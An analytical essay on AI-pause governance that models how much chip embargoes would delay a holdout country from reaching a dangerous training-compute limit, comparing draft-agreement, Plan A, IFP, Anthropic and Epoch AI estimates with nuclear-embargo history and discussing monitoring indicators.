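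Denying chips cannot keep many countries from training runs of 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 averages 400 trillion operations a second during training, 290 of them could finish such a run in 100 days. They would cost about $9 million at the draft agreement's price of about $500,000 for 16. Inspectors can stop runs of this size inside member states. Against a holdout, the coalition also needs to know how much more computing it would take to train a model it considers too dangerous to allow. Nobody knows that higher figure, so anyone estimating the delay has to assume one. In the calculations below, "the limit" means this higher figure.

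### The delays that pause proposals assume

The draft agreement estimates that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years." It cites a comparison of countries' AI models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It also estimates that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, but gives no source for this.

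The AI Futures Project published a more gradual proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips and assumes that untrackable computing will take ten years to become feasible. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the AI Futures Project claims that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the projects that everyone can inspect.

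*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives lead times for several levels of political will. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP) on slowing automated AI research and *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, both estimate how far the United States could stay ahead of China. Neither proposes a general halt.

| Source | Situation | Time | Basis |
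|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | United States pauses alone | About 6 months | Comparison of countries' models |
| Draft agreement | United States and China pause, others do not | A couple of years | The same comparison |
| Draft agreement | Chips and their supply chain dismantled | A decade or more | None given |
| Plan A | Before untrackable computing is feasible | 10 years | Planning assumption |
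| Greenblatt | Strong international cooperation | 10 years | Definition of the scenario |
| Greenblatt | US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Definition of the scenario |
| IFP | Tenfold American computing advantage | About 8 months | Current gap between models |
| IFP | Tighter controls and less copying of models | Over 2 years at best | Its own estimate, partly from industry |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls and less copying of models | 1 to 2 years | Its own judgment |

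The shorter figures are mostly lags, and the decade-long ones are assumptions about what a strong agreement could achieve. None comes from the record of a past embargo. The "couple of years", for example, is how far behind the next developer was when most countries could still buy chips, so an embargo might add to it. IFP and Anthropic both argue for tighter controls, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so their best-case estimates may be too optimistic.

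### What the holdout has to acquire

A training run needs a certain amount of computing, much as a first atomic bomb needs a certain amount of uranium or plutonium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international agreement on access to chips, calls the analogy between training and uranium enrichment "highly suggestive." In both cases, doubling the number of machines, whether chips or centrifuges, can finish the same job in about half the time. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given model needs, while the uranium needed for a given bomb design stays the same.

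Leaked chips also help a holdout sooner than leaked nuclear equipment does, because half the chips for a data center can do about half the work, while a reprocessing plant with only half its parts can't separate any plutonium.

A large holdout would start with the chips it already owned. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. It thought China could probably already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as those behind leading American training runs, by pooling its chips for a single project. It also thought China might later match clusters several times that size.

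CSIS expects that pooling old and smuggled chips will stop working in the long run, because a single leading model might need millions of chips by 2030. That argument is weaker during a pause, because if the leaders stop training larger models, the number of chips needed to match them stops rising and a holdout's pooled chips remain useful for longer.

The stock might also shrink. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft agreement, expects chips outside the coalition to wear out and become obsolete. This would help the coalition only if the holdout could not replace them.

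AI may speed up chip engineering. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor research and development, and a halt to new training would not remove models that people can already download. The Pakistani engineers who struggled with A. Q. Khan's incomplete centrifuge drawings had no comparable help.

### A holdout with a tenth of the computing

A simple formula combines a holdout's chips with its algorithms:

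years to the limit = log(computing needed ÷ computing owned) ÷ log(chip growth × algorithm gain)

Chip growth is the factor by which the holdout's computing power increases each year, and algorithm gain is the factor by which the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls each year.

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A holdout has a tenth of the computing it needs. If its stock doubles every year, it has enough in 3.3 years. If denial cuts growth to 25% a year, it needs 10.3 years, so denial delays it by 7.0 years.

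Now suppose that each year better algorithms also halve the computing needed. The holdout reaches the limit in 1.7 years without the embargo and 2.5 years with it. The embargo is as strict as before, but the delay falls from 7.0 years to about 0.9.

The delay shrinks because the holdout no longer depends on chips for all its progress. An embargo can slow the growth of its chip stock, but the number of chips it needs falls at the same speed with or without the embargo, and this helps the slower program most.

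The delay also depends on how fast the holdout's stock would have grown without the embargo. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the delay with algorithms halving the requirement rises from 0.9 years to 1.1. If smuggling or better domestic production raises growth under the embargo from 25% to 50%, the 0.9-year delay falls to about five months.

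Even a complete embargo might not delay the holdout for long. Suppose it gets no new chips and loses 20% of its computing each year as old chips fail. It would never reach the limit without better algorithms, but it would reach it in 4.9 years if better algorithms halved the computing required each year.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by finding models that match older ones with less training computing, or by fitting a statistical relationship to many models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed for the main stage of training halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold fall each year, close to the threefold fall that the draft agreement uses.

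Later estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but called the method quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. This estimate counts better algorithms, better training data, and the further training that developers give a model after the main stage.

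A holdout trying to match existing models may improve faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated, from 2023 to 2025 data, that the computing developers needed to reach a capability level someone else had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the method used to combine the trends. It forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

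The table applies some of these rates to the same holdout, which starts with a tenth of the computing it needs.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years if stock doubles | Years if stock grows 25% | Delay from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 10.3 | 7.0 years |
| Twofold (low end for Epoch AI and MIRI) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 10 months |
| Threefold (draft agreement) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5 months |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 months |
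| 20-fold (MIRI's forecast for catching up) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 month |
| 50-fold (high end for Epoch AI) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Under 1 month |

The lower rows probably understate how much denying chips would delay a holdout, because some of the measured progress came from distillation. Distillation could bring a holdout close to the models that existed when the pause began, but it would help little after that.

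Algorithmic progress may also depend on having many chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few innovations account for most of the measured gains and that they save far more computing in large training runs than in small ones. The estimated total gain over a decade is about 22,000-fold for large runs but could be only 20-fold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts computing by half at 10¹⁵ operations and by 99.9% at 10²⁵. A holdout with only enough chips for small runs would gain little from such a method, and its researchers might not notice that the method was worth pursuing.

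Epoch AI thinks this effect is important but warns that the evidence for it is extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ operations. Chips also matter, according to Anthropic, because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

If a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress, denying a holdout chips delays it much longer. Suppose the requirement falls threefold a year for a holdout whose stock doubles annually, but only 1.5-fold for one whose stock grows by 25%. The first holdout then meets the requirement in 1.3 years and the second in 3.7, so the delay is 2.4 years instead of five months. The coalition therefore needs to know how much the holdout can learn from others, because a country that can read about new methods in published papers loses less from having few chips for its own experiments.

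The draft agreement would restrict research as well as chips, partly because research reduces the computation needed to train a model. If that amount falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in about four years, and the draft requires no approval for training runs below that level. If it falls tenfold each year, the model would reach 10²² in two years.

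Average rates also hide sudden advances. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. In the example without other algorithmic progress, one such advance at the start would reduce the holdout's time under denial from 10.3 years to 1.5.

### When the leader stops

A lag gives a paused leader some extra time, but only once. After the holdout catches up with the models that existed when the pause began, the lead provides no further protection.

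Catching up can take longer than the lag itself. Gan models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time to catch a leader that has stopped is:

months to catch up = log(1 + share copied × gap ÷ own speed) ÷ share copied

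The logarithm here is natural. Suppose the leader is six units ahead and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but it takes 12 because copying slows as the gap narrows. If chip denial halves the speed of the follower's own research and leaves copying unaffected, catching up takes about 16.5 months, a delay of about 4.5 months.

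In Gan's fuller model, a follower six months behind also takes 12 months to catch up. This isn't independent confirmation, because Gan chose the inputs to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The model is more useful for showing what happens when countries keep adding chips during the pause. If the follower complies for a year and then starts training secretly, it catches up in 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, it catches up in 5.7. A follower with as many chips as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start.

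A follower advances more slowly once it has caught up with the leader's old AI models, because it has nobody left to copy. In Gan's model, the follower's own research then runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could manage. A coalition that pauses well short of the level it considers dangerous would therefore have more time than the catch-up figure suggests.

Gan's model applies to rivals that both agree to pause. A rival that never agrees starts training on the first day, so the coalition gets the 12 months only once.

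### Which past cases resemble which holdout

The closest evidence for a large industrial state is China's record with chips and lithography. Such a state could pool its existing chips while trying to build its own factories. Low and colleagues estimate that Chinese immersion DUV machines will be in large-scale use in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. The most relevant nuclear estimate comes from Union Carbide's engineers, who thought an advanced country would lose three years without an American centrifuge design. Average delays for poorer countries are less relevant, because they partly reflect weak industry.

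However, most of the pause proposals make China a founding member. MIRI argues that if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The main holdouts might then be wealthy countries without an advanced chip industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips.

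A small importer might never manage to build a chip industry, so the time needed to build one matters little. Union Carbide's engineers reached a similar conclusion about centrifuges in the least industrialized countries. The coalition would need to know how many chips the importer bought before the embargo and how many it could still smuggle or rent. Pakistan's purchasing network is a better guide to those numbers than the average length of a weapons program.

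Suppose an importer has 1% of the computing it needs to reach the limit, and an embargo makes its stock shrink by 20% a year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the importer reaches the limit in 5.3 years, compared with 2.6 if its stock had doubled every year. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the times are 2.2 and 1.5 years. The embargo therefore adds between eight months and 2.7 years of delay, more than it did for the country that started with a tenth, because the importer has further to go and its stock is shrinking.

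Leakage could remove much of that gain. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing as China but, because of leakage and approved sales, have only about ten times as much available. IFP also reports that, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly served as grey markets for China, and rejects the idea that American chips are a permanent chokepoint.

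A coalition that included China and the cloud companies' home countries could close some of these routes. MIRI's draft proposal would keep countries that stayed out from using members' chips remotely for training. But a member that left might be more dangerous than any country that never joined, because the members would own most of the world's AI chips. The draft would give a departing state 12 months to help disable its large clusters, but the coalition could not count on that state to cooperate.

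### For and against using the historical figures

A chip embargo would rely on the same basic method as past embargoes, withholding goods that few suppliers can make. This method may work better for AI chips than it did for nuclear equipment, because Khan bought from hundreds of companies, while ASML alone makes EUV machines and three companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. If the chip suppliers agreed to an embargo, they might cause a longer delay than the Nuclear Suppliers Group could.

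Historical delay figures also reflect problems that planners tend to leave out. In past programs, some suppliers sold despite the controls, governments bought parts that nobody had thought to control, and leaders ruined their own projects. A forecast that starts from an ideal embargo includes none of this. The alternative to historical figures is often expert judgment, which has a mixed record of predicting dates.

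The strongest reason not to apply the nuclear delay figures to a chip-based pause is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a holdout needs, whereas no nuclear program could count on needing a tenth as much uranium every year. Knowledge of how to train AI also spreads more easily, since a training method can be sent as a file or remembered by an engineer. The nuclear estimates are also very uncertain. For Pakistan, the evidence is consistent with anything from no delay to six years.

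A success rate that is good enough for nuclear weapons might be too low for a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. A pause meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would fail if one holdout built one.

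The historical evidence is most useful for estimating how an embargo changes a holdout's chip supply, including leakage and domestic production. A planner can enter that estimate into the formula as chip growth, along with a separate estimate for algorithms. Adding a historical delay in years directly to the holdout's schedule is a mistake. An embargo might delay a country's first advanced chip factory by ten years, but the country might still reach the limit in 2.5 years with better algorithms and the chips it can get.

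### Planning for the low end

A single best estimate doesn't show how much the possible delays vary. Suppose a planner considers the first four rows of the table equally likely, with delays of seven years, ten months, five months and two months. The average is just over two years, but the delay would be less than one year in three of the four cases.

Overestimating the delay is also more dangerous than underestimating it. If the delay is shorter than the coalition prepared for, the holdout may train a dangerous model before anyone can respond, whereas if it is longer, the coalition has spent money on inspections and intelligence earlier than necessary. This is a good reason to base monitoring and enforcement deadlines on the low end of the range.

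The coalition has to detect cheating and respond to it within the time available. Gan gives the example of a rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year. If a member starts training secretly one year into the pause, inspectors who find out ten months later have met the rule, but the member overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. CSIS thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. With a lag that long, a ten-month delay could run out before the coalition knew it had started.

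Planning only for the low end of the range is also risky. The enforcement measures in MIRI's proposal escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware, so a coalition that always assumed the shortest delay might use force against a project that was years from the limit. It might also abandon an embargo because the shortest estimated delay was only a month or two, even though having fewer chips also limits how many training runs a holdout can attempt and how many copies of its models it can run. The coalition should use the low end to decide when defenses must be ready, but consider the whole range when deciding whether the embargo is worthwhile.

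### Signs that the delay is shrinking

The most direct indicator is the number of chips outside the coalition's control. The draft agreement stresses the absolute number over the share, and Plan A's tracking target shows why. CSIS estimates that the United States and China together had about 19 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Meeting Plan A's target of tracking 98.5% of them would leave about 285,000 unaccounted for, nearly three times the 100,000 chips in CSIS's example of a leading training run.

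Sustained output of working chips from a holdout's own factories would indicate domestic production, and it matters more than the unveiling of a prototype. Electricity use may reveal large computing clusters, but CSIS warns that a government could hide one at an aluminum smelter or near a large hydroelectric dam, where heavy demand would look normal.

Ordinary computers could become a way around chip controls. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A treats it as a warning sign if consumer hardware production grows to about twice its current level. At that point governments might need to cap production or redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI.

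The coalition could track algorithmic progress by recording the least computing anyone has used to reach a fixed level of ability. If that figure starts falling tenfold a year instead of threefold, the delay in the example drops from five months to two, even if the holdout gets no more chips. The coalition would need to revise its delay estimate immediately if a new design worked much better than its predecessors or if several leading researchers left for a holdout.

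The coalition would also have to watch for the theft of a finished model. IFP says AI companies cannot currently prevent capable states from stealing model weights, the numbers that training produces. A holdout that stole a leading model's weights would not need the chips to train its own, so any delay in reaching that level would end with the theft.
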